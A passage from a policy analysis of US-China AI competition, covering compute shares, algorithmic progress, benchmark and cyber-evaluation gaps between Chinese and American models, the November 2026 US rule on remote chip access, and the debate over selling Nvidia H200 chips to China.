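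These groups overlap but matter in different ways. A Chinese-born engineer at Anthropic contributes to American research, not Chinese research, unless that person moves back. A programmer who builds shopping apps with AI adds to Nvidia's sales but does little to help train a frontier model. Nobody seriously disputes that China has many good AI researchers, including Patel. How much a researcher can achieve with little compute matters more than whether the true share is 30% or 50%.

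Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's that gives a rough answer:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If China and the United States had equally good researchers in equal numbers, as Huang's 50% would roughly allow, China's progress under the formula would depend on its share of compute. With a tenth of the American research compute, China would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the American rate, and would need 6.6 times as many researchers to match that rate without more compute. With a fifth of the compute, it would progress at 48% of the American rate and need 3.7 times as many researchers.

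The exponents are a modelling choice, and Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on them. The formula also ignores that Chinese researchers can learn from published papers and other companies' models instead of discovering everything themselves. But Huang's "army of AI researchers" can make up for a large shortage of compute only if labour counts for much more than this formula assumes, or if China can borrow most of its ideas.

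### How fast algorithms improve

Recent evidence supports Huang's claim that most advances in AI came from better algorithms. Kaplan also attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines the results of many tests on one scale to compare models that never took the same test. It estimates that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given level of capability to about a sixth each year.

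At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. Later developers may need even less if the first to reach a given level of capability used more compute than necessary.

On these numbers, "most" is only just right. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows by a factor of four to five each year, though it has little data after early 2025. Multiplying a sixfold improvement in algorithms by a 4.5-fold increase in compute gives a 27-fold annual gain, and algorithms account for 54% of it on a logarithmic scale. Huang made hardware look less important by comparing algorithms with Moore's law, which he put at 25% a year. But most of the growth in compute comes from buying more chips, which export controls limit.

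The two gains are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A country limited to smaller runs would get less from the same idea, and might not notice that the idea was good.

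### Whether better algorithms need compute

The best recent evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

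This supports Huang's claim, since it shows a developer speeding up without a matching increase in the size of its training runs. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative.

Tadepalli interprets the same assessment differently, putting AI's share of the acceleration below 50% after allowing for extra research compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to give them more compute for testing their ideas. The AI assistants also run on chips, so in a laboratory that relies on them, part of the formula's labour term is compute. A Chinese company with fewer chips has to divide them between the assistants and the experiments.

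Kaplan, whose figure is the best evidence for Huang on the size of a single run, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because a training run can need little compute even if the search for better methods behind it used a great deal. Once those methods are known, other developers can use them without repeating the search.

How much this helps China depends on how quickly the methods spread. If a Chinese developer had a tenth of an American rival's compute and got every new method at the same time, sixfold annual gains would let it match the rival's current model in about 15 months. If its compute also doubled every year, it would take about 11 months. Any method the American company kept secret would lengthen the delay.

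## What Chinese AI companies have built and what limits them

By the arithmetic above, a Chinese developer with a tenth of the compute would be about 15 months behind even if it got every new method immediately. Chinese companies have done better. Estimates of their lag in 2026 range from about three to eight months, depending on the test.

### The gap in general ability

Two weeks after Huang's interview, CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI models, put the gap at about eight months. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in five fields. It combined the results using a method from exam design, which gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score.

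A lead of 200 points on this scale means three times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. These are some of the results behind the scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
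| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

In DeepSeek's own tests, its model matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and two of them, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use questions that aren't public. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on those two than on well-known math and science tests, which a developer can prepare a model for, deliberately or not. CAISI's eight-month figure is therefore more trustworthy than DeepSeek's, but it covers only publicly released models, so it leaves out Mythos Preview.

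China's gap with the United States seemed to shrink in July, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap within "weeks".

Moonshot followed it in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, this is the same base model with far more compute used in the later stages of training, mainly reinforcement learning. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Moonshot reports a score of 65.7%, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

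Kimi K3.1 Pro does less well in broader comparisons. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American proprietary model. That American model may not have been the best one available, so the figure doesn't show that China is 93 days behind.

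The gap has probably narrowed since April, but these figures don't show by how much because they come from different tests. Moonshot and DeepSeek also each had an incentive to choose benchmarks that suited their models.

Even an eight-month lag corresponds to a smaller compute gap than the one between the United States and China. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and the improvements spread immediately, an eight-month lag is equivalent to the leader having 6^(8/12), or about 3.3, times as much training compute. For a three-month lag, the factor is about 1.6. The United States has roughly five to fourteen times as much compute as China, depending on whose chips are counted.

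Part of the explanation is that a developer with few chips can put a large share of them into its main training run, while American laboratories use most of their chips for other work. This helps Huang's case, because one determined company can train more than China's total compute suggests. But Chinese developers have also had help from outside China, which the benchmark scores don't show.

### Whether anyone has matched Mythos Preview

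Huang's claim concerned Mythos Preview, which stood out from other models for its skill at hacking. In April, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that runs from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

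According to AISI, a later version of Anthropic's model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to solve a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Chinese models were not far behind the American ones of early 2026. In July, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 came closest to Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, on 70 narrow hacking tests, but got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on a longer network attack.

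If that lag had also applied to Mythos Preview, a Chinese model would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. But AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Mythos Preview and fell well short of it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models at developing exploits and at attacking a simulated network, "The Last Ones". Kimi K3 completed that attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

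One success in ten is weak evidence. A model that succeeds 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview did in April, would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. The exploit tests are stronger evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained the ability to run any code on the target machine in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Exploit development was also where Mythos Preview had improved most on earlier models, so Kimi K3 was weakest at the skill that worried Patel.

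K3.1 Pro came out within the window that AISI's usual lag would suggest, but it can't settle the matter because Moonshot deliberately weakened its hacking ability. The company removed hacking material from the model's training data and reinforcement-learning tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI tools for generating malware and restricting exports of those for finding vulnerabilities.

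By early December, no published independent test had shown a Chinese model matching Mythos Preview's hacking ability, so nobody has yet confirmed Huang's claim by building such a model. His claim that China has the compute could still be true, because a company can own enough chips without having the methods or the wish to train one. Future tests of public models will reveal less about what China can do if its companies keep holding this ability back, and they won't cover models that a company or government keeps to itself.

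### Rented chips and American outputs

A strong Chinese model would prove that China has enough compute only if the developer trained it on chips in China. The Carnegie Endowment reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is a much clearer case because Meituan used only Chinese chips, but that run probably took only about a tenth of Kaplan's 10^26 operations. In its account of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot says it used substantially more compute than before in the later stages of training, but it doesn't name the chips or say where they were.

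Chinese developers may also learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The student model gets worked answers to copy, so it needs less trial and error and therefore less compute. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits. A developer that collected millions of answers from the public version of an American model would get plenty of good programming and mathematics but little advanced hacking, because that version refuses most such requests. AISI and CAISI switched these safeguards off for their tests, so they measured abilities that a paying customer couldn't have copied.

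Kimi K3 was strong at general work and weak at exploits, which fits this account. But the results would look the same if Moonshot had simply paid little attention to hacking, so they don't establish that Moonshot copied anyone.

Distillation makes the evidence on compute harder to interpret. If Chinese companies can copy much of an American model's ability, they need fewer chips to come close to it, which supports Huang's view that chip limits don't keep capabilities out of China. But a company that depends on copying can't be the first to reach a new capability, and it has little to copy when an American developer keeps a model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

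### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, the US government restricted remote access to computing, which partly tests how much Chinese developers depend on foreign chips. Renting those chips remotely had been legal until then. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing capacity over a network wasn't an export. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

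The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, mostly leaves that reading in place and restricts the supply of chips instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau.

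"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up over the chips that serve such customers. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. An H200 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. That fits with the January rule on the H200, in which BIS (2026) set a limit of 21,000 for chips of that class. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives the threshold in practical terms:

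| | Chips | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold in H100s or H200s | 760 | 1 |
| The threshold in B200s, at 8-bit speed | 330 | 1 |
| A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, on H100s | 29,000 | 38 |
| Tencent's December 2025 deal in Japan, in B200s | 15,000 | 45 |

The limit is therefore very low for a frontier developer. Running 760 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation would complete a little under 10^25 operations. That would be useful for experiments or a smaller model, but is only about a tenth of a 10^26-operation run. A Chinese company can't avoid the limit just by splitting a job among several buildings, because BIS counts linked data centres as one if their operator runs them as a unit.

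Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US government says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Operators in other countries, such as Tencent's Japanese supplier, don't need this licence, but the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to them.

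The rule has gaps. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and an inspector may struggle to tell whether a company like ByteDance is using a chip to rank videos or to train a language model. A supplier also needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of how the buyer will use the chips. But the requirement also covers later changes in use, so an operator can't install chips for a local customer and then quietly reassign them to a Chinese one.

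Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's assertions about the legal status of earlier deals contestable. Even so, an operator that wants to keep buying Nvidia's chips has a strong reason to comply.

BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipping chips to China, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule came a few days after Huang resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

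### What Chinese companies say they lack

Huang said in May that Chinese companies had all the chips they needed at home. If that were true, losing foreign chips would hardly matter to them. Two of the largest Chinese companies reported their earnings within days of the announcement.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the company would now take longer to train the next version of Hunyuan, its main language model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. But James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, expected no impact on Tencent's cloud business, which mostly does inference. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) quotes him as saying that Tencent could run inference on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

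Mitchell's distinction fits the technical evidence that Huawei's Ascend chips come closer to Nvidia's in inference than in training. Lau's statement also implies that Tencent had been counting on foreign chips for at least part of its training.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the rule would affect the next year's products and services. He suggested that cloud revenue growth could slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45% before recovering by 2028. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that he also said Alibaba might scale back its long-term target for building data centres.

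Wu thought it was too early to know how the rule would affect Alibaba's Qwen models. He said that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip division, could already support the training of "ultra-large-scale" models, but he didn't expect production to ramp up until 2027 or 2028. After that, he said, Alibaba would have more control over how quickly it improves its models.

The evidence on DeepSeek is less direct. In April, Patel cited its founder on the shortage. In November, Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of over a year for the latest chips and that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity.

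A long wait may partly reflect the size of the order. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, which is at least half of what Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. Any company ordering that large a share of a new chip's output should expect to wait, whatever the state of the market. But if compute were as abundant as Huang said, DeepSeek could buy or rent it elsewhere while it waited.

### How much compute the rule puts at risk

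Overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms, according to Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, whom Kok and colleagues interviewed. ChinaTalk's April estimate was a little higher, at more than a third.

The rule affects planned growth even more than current use. Before the announcement, IFP had projected that the compute Chinese firms could use overseas would rise from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. If the rule holds it at 1 million, Chinese firms will have 1.8 million H100e less than projected. Huawei would need about two years to make that much at its expected 2026 output.

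IFP favours export controls, and its projection assumes that suppliers would have had enough chips to sell and that Chinese companies could have afforded them. The starting figure is more reliable because it matches ChinaTalk's count. Combining it with Wang's 30% gives a total of about 3.3 million H100e, including 2.3 million in China.

By late November, the rule had already delayed some of the growth. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. The loan would buy at most 12,000 B300s at roughly $40,000 each, or about 27,000 H100e. Ho said at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. He expects the release of new models to "slow down significantly".

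If a company trains its model on 100 units of compute and loses the 30 that are abroad, a 90-day training run would take about 129 days. If it does all its training abroad and its chips at home are busy serving users, losing the overseas compute would force it to choose between serving those users and training its next model. Lau's and Mitchell's comments suggest that Tencent is closer to the second case, since they expect training to slow and inference to continue.

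Small developers have fewer options. Ho considers Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable because they own little hardware and would have to rent it from rivals such as Alibaba and Tencent. If he is right, the rule could hurt the company that built China's strongest open model more than it hurts larger companies.

### Whether the shortage is as bad as it sounds

Executives have reasons to exaggerate a shortage. It gives them an excuse for slow progress when they face investors, and it strengthens their case for help from Beijing or leniency from Washington. Tencent's net profit grew by only 0.3% in the quarter, and Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) attributes weak profits to the company's spending on AI, so Lau may well prefer to talk about American rules rather than that spending.

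They also have reasons to play down a shortage. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so Wu benefits when investors think highly of its chips. Statements against the speaker's own interest are the most credible. A chief executive who tells shareholders that his fastest-growing business may slow down is probably sincere. Neither Lau nor Wu blamed the rule for everything.

Money limits some Chinese companies as much as chips do. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. A developer with so little income would rent fewer chips than its American rivals even if supply were unlimited. This doesn't apply to Tencent, whose quarterly capital spending rose 527% in a year to $12.2 billion. The increase also suggests that Tencent is finding a good deal of equipment to buy, though it may not be getting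 much more compute if prices are rising.

The Chinese government's behaviour is the best evidence against an acute shortage. It has withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s, whose combined compute is close to 70% of what Huawei was expected to produce in 2026. A government that thought its AI companies were desperate would presumably let the chips in. But it may have decided to accept slower progress for a few years to guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market, in which case the shortage could be real and partly self-inflicted.

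Chinese companies will also adapt. They can apply for licences, rent from many unconnected data centres that each stay below the limit, move inference to Chinese chips to free their Nvidia chips for training, or use smuggled chips. Lau expects the controls to "speed up" China's own chip industry, as Huang had warned. None of this would replace a large cluster abroad within months, but it might over several years, especially if CXMT solves its problems with memory.

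The evidence so far concerns the rule's expected effects. On 5 December the rule had been in force for 16 days, and data centres with Chinese customers could keep serving them until February while they sought licences. The paused loan and the suspended deliveries affect future capacity. Lau's and Wu's forecasts contradict Huang's statement that China has "all the chips they need", but are compatible with his narrower claim about a single model, because both men expect delay and neither said that his company would be unable to train its next model.

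## Whether the United States gains by selling AI chips to China

Slowing down Chinese AI companies benefits the United States somewhat, but Huang thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. He argues that selling them Nvidia chips keeps China's programmers on American software, earns American firms money and makes Huawei compete for its home market. He thinks a ban gives Huawei that market and speeds up the development of China's own chip industry.

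Huang expects China to spread its AI technology as it did 5G, the mobile networks in which Huawei became a world leader. He said that isolation in China gave Huawei "a billion phone users all to themselves", according to the event transcript in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). Huawei grew large in that market, then exported to the countries of the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

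The comparison leaves out supply. Huawei grew in 5G while Taiwanese factories could still legally make its chips. As the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party points out, Huawei has been under a strict US export ban since 2020. It now can't make enough AI chips to fill Chinese orders, let alone foreign ones.

Huang also said that China's chip industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20% to 30%. At those rates, Huawei, which has roughly 4% of Nvidia's output, would catch up in about seven years. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output of AI compute to more than quadruple between 2026 and 2028, which is much faster than 30% a year, and Huawei's to change far less.

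Revenue from selling chips to China matters less than it once did. McGuire puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls at 20% to 25%. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports licensed sales to China of $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in the previous quarter. Huang has called China a $50 billion AI market, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). If that figure is annual and Nvidia won the whole market, its revenue would rise by about 13%.

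Some of that gain would come at the expense of other customers. The House Select Committee argues that each H200 sent to China uses advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that American buyers also need. The H200 competes for these supplies more with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use a similar generation of memory, than with its newest Rubin chips, which use a later one.

### How CUDA holds developers

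CUDA is the software programmers use to run code on Nvidia's chips. Most developers write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, whose commands are much the same on any chip. The framework carries out each command by running a kernel, a short program that performs one operation on one kind of chip. Nvidia and its users have spent years writing and tuning kernels for CUDA.

CANN is Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software. A team that moves a model from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend chips has to find or write a CANN kernel for each operation, work out again how to divide the model among chips, and check that small rounding differences haven't made the results worse.

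The cost of moving ties down small customers more than large ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose the move takes $15 million of engineers' time and each chip costs $20,000. A developer buying 100,000 chips spends $2 billion on them, so the move adds less than 1%. A company buying 500 chips spends $10 million, so the move costs more than the chips.

Huang and Patel disagree largely because they have different buyers in mind. Patel's example was Anthropic, which runs its models on three kinds of chip. Huang replied that switching takes "a lot of work" and pointed to buyers in the Middle East and the global south, who want a model that works "out of the box". He is probably right about those buyers, but most of the H200s sold to China would go to companies like Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which are large enough to pay for a switch.

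Open models weaken lock-in further, because one team can adapt a popular model to a new chip and everyone else can use the result. Patel thought Nvidia's engineers were good enough to do this for any important Chinese model. Huang answered that "AI is more than kernel optimization", though he also said Nvidia would do its best.

Huang replied that computing platforms are harder to leave than a brand of car. That answers Patel's example of Tesla, but not his example of Apple. The iPhone has a large software ecosystem, yet strong Chinese phone makers still emerged. App developers write for both the iPhone and its competitors, much as Anthropic writes software for more than one kind of chip.

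Patel also doubted that Huawei could win abroad with 7nm chips when Nvidia will be selling 1.6nm ones. Huang replied that better transistors made Blackwell only about 75% better than Hopper, while the whole system was 50 times better. He concluded that design and software matter more than the process node. The 50-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the specifications, which list a B200 as having 2.3 times the 8-bit speed of an H100. And if design and software matter most, Nvidia has the advantage in foreign markets, which makes Huang's fear of losing them less plausible.

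The best evidence that lock-in is real comes from China. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach reviewed Chinese commentary on whether to buy the H200. They found a warning in a July 2025 *People's Daily* interview that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers, and a similar point in business newspapers about the cost of switching. The lock-in that Huang's theory relies on therefore gives Beijing a reason to refuse the chips.

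### Chinese models on Huawei chips

DeepSeek has moved partway toward the "horrible outcome" Huang described, since it plans to use Ascend chips for inference but not for training. Meituan went further with LongCat-2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips.

Most companies still divide the work as DeepSeek does. The House Select Committee says Chinese firms use domestic chips largely for simpler inference. The technology analyst Chen Jing describes a similar split in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

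Huawei is also trying to take over inference work that suits the H200. In June 2026, Huawei and a unit of China Mobile tested an Ascend system on a live telecom network, using long inputs, which depend on fast memory. The Global Times article about the test gives no speeds or costs, so it shows only that the system ran.

A model that comes out on Huawei chips first doesn't necessarily run best on them. In Huawei's own tests, a 910C served DeepSeek's R1 about as fast as an Nvidia Hopper did, and Nvidia has released much faster chips since. A head start can also be short. Huawei had R1 running on its Ascend chips within months, and Nvidia could do the same with a model released first on Huawei's chips.

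A developer can also design a model for one company's hardware, as the Pangu Ultra MoE team did when it chose wide layers to suit Huawei's Ascend chips. But wide layers help any chip whose memory is slow relative to its arithmetic speed, and this is even more true of Nvidia's B200 than of the Ascend 910C. Huang's argument holds only if Chinese models run noticeably worse on American chips, and there is little sign of that yet.

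### Whether Huawei replaces the chips Nvidia doesn't sell

Huang told Patel that Huawei would make up for whatever Nvidia didn't ship. In revenue terms, this has roughly happened. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from over 20% to about 2.5%, partly because Nvidia grew fast elsewhere. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026.

Nvidia's sales to China can't displace more chips than Huawei can make. McGuire considered exports of three million H200s in 2026, equal to about 3 million H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI estimates Huawei's entire output for the year at 880,000 H100e. Even if the H200s had displaced all of Huawei's chips, China would have gained a net total of more than 2.1 million H100e.

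McGuire thought China couldn't make that much in a year until at least 2028, and Epoch AI has more recently projected 2029 or later. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had split the three million chips equally, each would have received 750,000. The largest AI data centre in the world at the time had the equivalent of 275,000.

The three million figure is hypothetical and far exceeds what either government has approved. A sale of 600,000 H200s could in principle displace an equal amount of Huawei's compute. But Huawei has sold out of its best chips, so if one company bought H200s instead of Ascends, another would buy the Ascends. For now, nearly every H200 that enters China adds to the country's total compute.

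Huang has a better case over a longer period. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose sharply only after the controls began. Customers who can't buy from Nvidia give Huawei revenue, and their engineers find the faults in its software. Chen, like Huang, predicts that Chinese developers will put their effort into domestic hardware and that CUDA's advantage will weaken.

Some of the growth in China's chip industry that Huang blames on export controls would have happened anyway, because China was trying to build its own chips long before the ban. The House Select Committee traces this effort to the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 and the national AI strategy of 2017. Wang and Delach report that Beijing is subsidising its chipmakers with as much as $70 billion.

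Huawei also can't buy everything it needs, because its output depends on SMIC and CXMT, which rely partly on machines that the United States and its allies restrict. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes selling China either powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The two bans work better together, since the equipment ban slows the growth in Chinese chipmaking that the chip ban encourages. But the equipment ban has gaps. The House Select Committee found that China spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking products and services in 2024.

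### The H200 after January 2026

H200 sales were the first real test of Huang's policy, and the Chinese government did at least as much as the American one to limit them. After Washington moved to allow sales in January, Beijing approved purchases of about 400,000 H200s by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Wang and Delach report that it also considered making buyers purchase a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order. In early February the US State Department pushed for tighter terms, and a national security review held up licences.

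Nvidia's H200 chips reached China only in the summer, and in small numbers. Reuters reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

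About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but Beijing was withholding approval for large imports because it was reluctant to rely more on American technology. The stockpile equals about a third of the 1.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China in April.

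The figure of 600,000 chips may be too high. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October were $2.4 billion. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, the average price was $4,000, about a tenth of the price of a B300. Nvidia may have sold many of the chips earlier, or may not have booked all the sales yet. Otherwise, the stockpile is smaller than the two people said.

On 17 November, Colette Kress, who ran Nvidia between Huang's resignation and his return, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to Reuters. Beijing's refusal to let the chips in would explain the halt, but so would pressure from Washington, which had announced its rule on rented compute the day before.

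McGuire argued in December 2025 that China's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. China was then offered a much better chip and mostly refused that too, so his explanation now looks doubtful. Wang and Delach give more convincing reasons. Washington had cut off the H20 without warning in April 2025, which left Chinese users of the chip exposed. Chinese commentators also worried that Nvidia's chips contained backdoors, which Nvidia denied, and that its sales would take customers from domestic chipmakers.

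Huang's policy has a serious problem, because American sales can't deny Huawei a protected market if Beijing protects that market. Huang partly acknowledged this in December 2025, when he joked that Nvidia was "the first company in history that has been banned on both sides".

Beijing's selective approach also makes the sales that go through less useful to the United States. The House Select Committee quotes Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, as saying that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". If China imports H200s to train its best models and uses Chinese chips for most other work, it gets help where it is weakest while Huawei keeps most of its customers.

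### A cap on total compute or a limit on each chip

If the United States sells China some chips, it has to decide where to stop. Representative John Moolenaar has proposed two quite different limits.

Moolenaar proposed capping China's total compute at 10% of America's in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", meaning chips too weak to need a licence but powerful in large numbers. According to ChinaTalk, he also took memory and network bandwidth into account. Moolenaar shared Huang's premise that China can add compute by "gang[ing] up more chips", but drew the opposite conclusion, that the total should be limited.

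His SCALE Act, which he introduced in April 2026, would instead limit the performance of each chip. American companies could sell China chips with up to 110% of the performance of the best chip China makes at scale. ChinaTalk prefers this approach because it thinks the quality of the best chips decides who builds the most powerful model.

The table shows how the SCALE Act would treat the H200 if "performance" meant total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the existing export rules. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

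| Best Chinese chip made at scale | Its TPP | Limit at 110% | Could Nvidia sell the H200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 13,200 | No |
| Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 8,800 | No |
| Ascend 960, due in 2027 | about 16,000 | about 17,600 | Yes |

The H20, at about 2,400, would pass in every case. If the limit also covered memory bandwidth, the H20 would fail against the 910C but pass against the 950DT.

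Both limits depend on facts that are hard to establish. A cap of ten per cent of America's roughly 14.4 million H100e would be 1.44 million. China's official figures imply that the country has either 0.95 million or 1.9 million, depending on the number format, so officials couldn't be sure whether China was above the cap.

The SCALE Act needs a definition of "at scale" because its limit on chip sales depends on which chips China makes at scale. The House Select Committee wrote in 2026 that SMIC had yet to produce advanced logic chips at production volume, while SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. An official who accepted the committee's account might conclude that China had no chip to set the limit by, while one who accepted SemiAnalysis's estimate would allow sales of chips up to slightly better than an Ascend.

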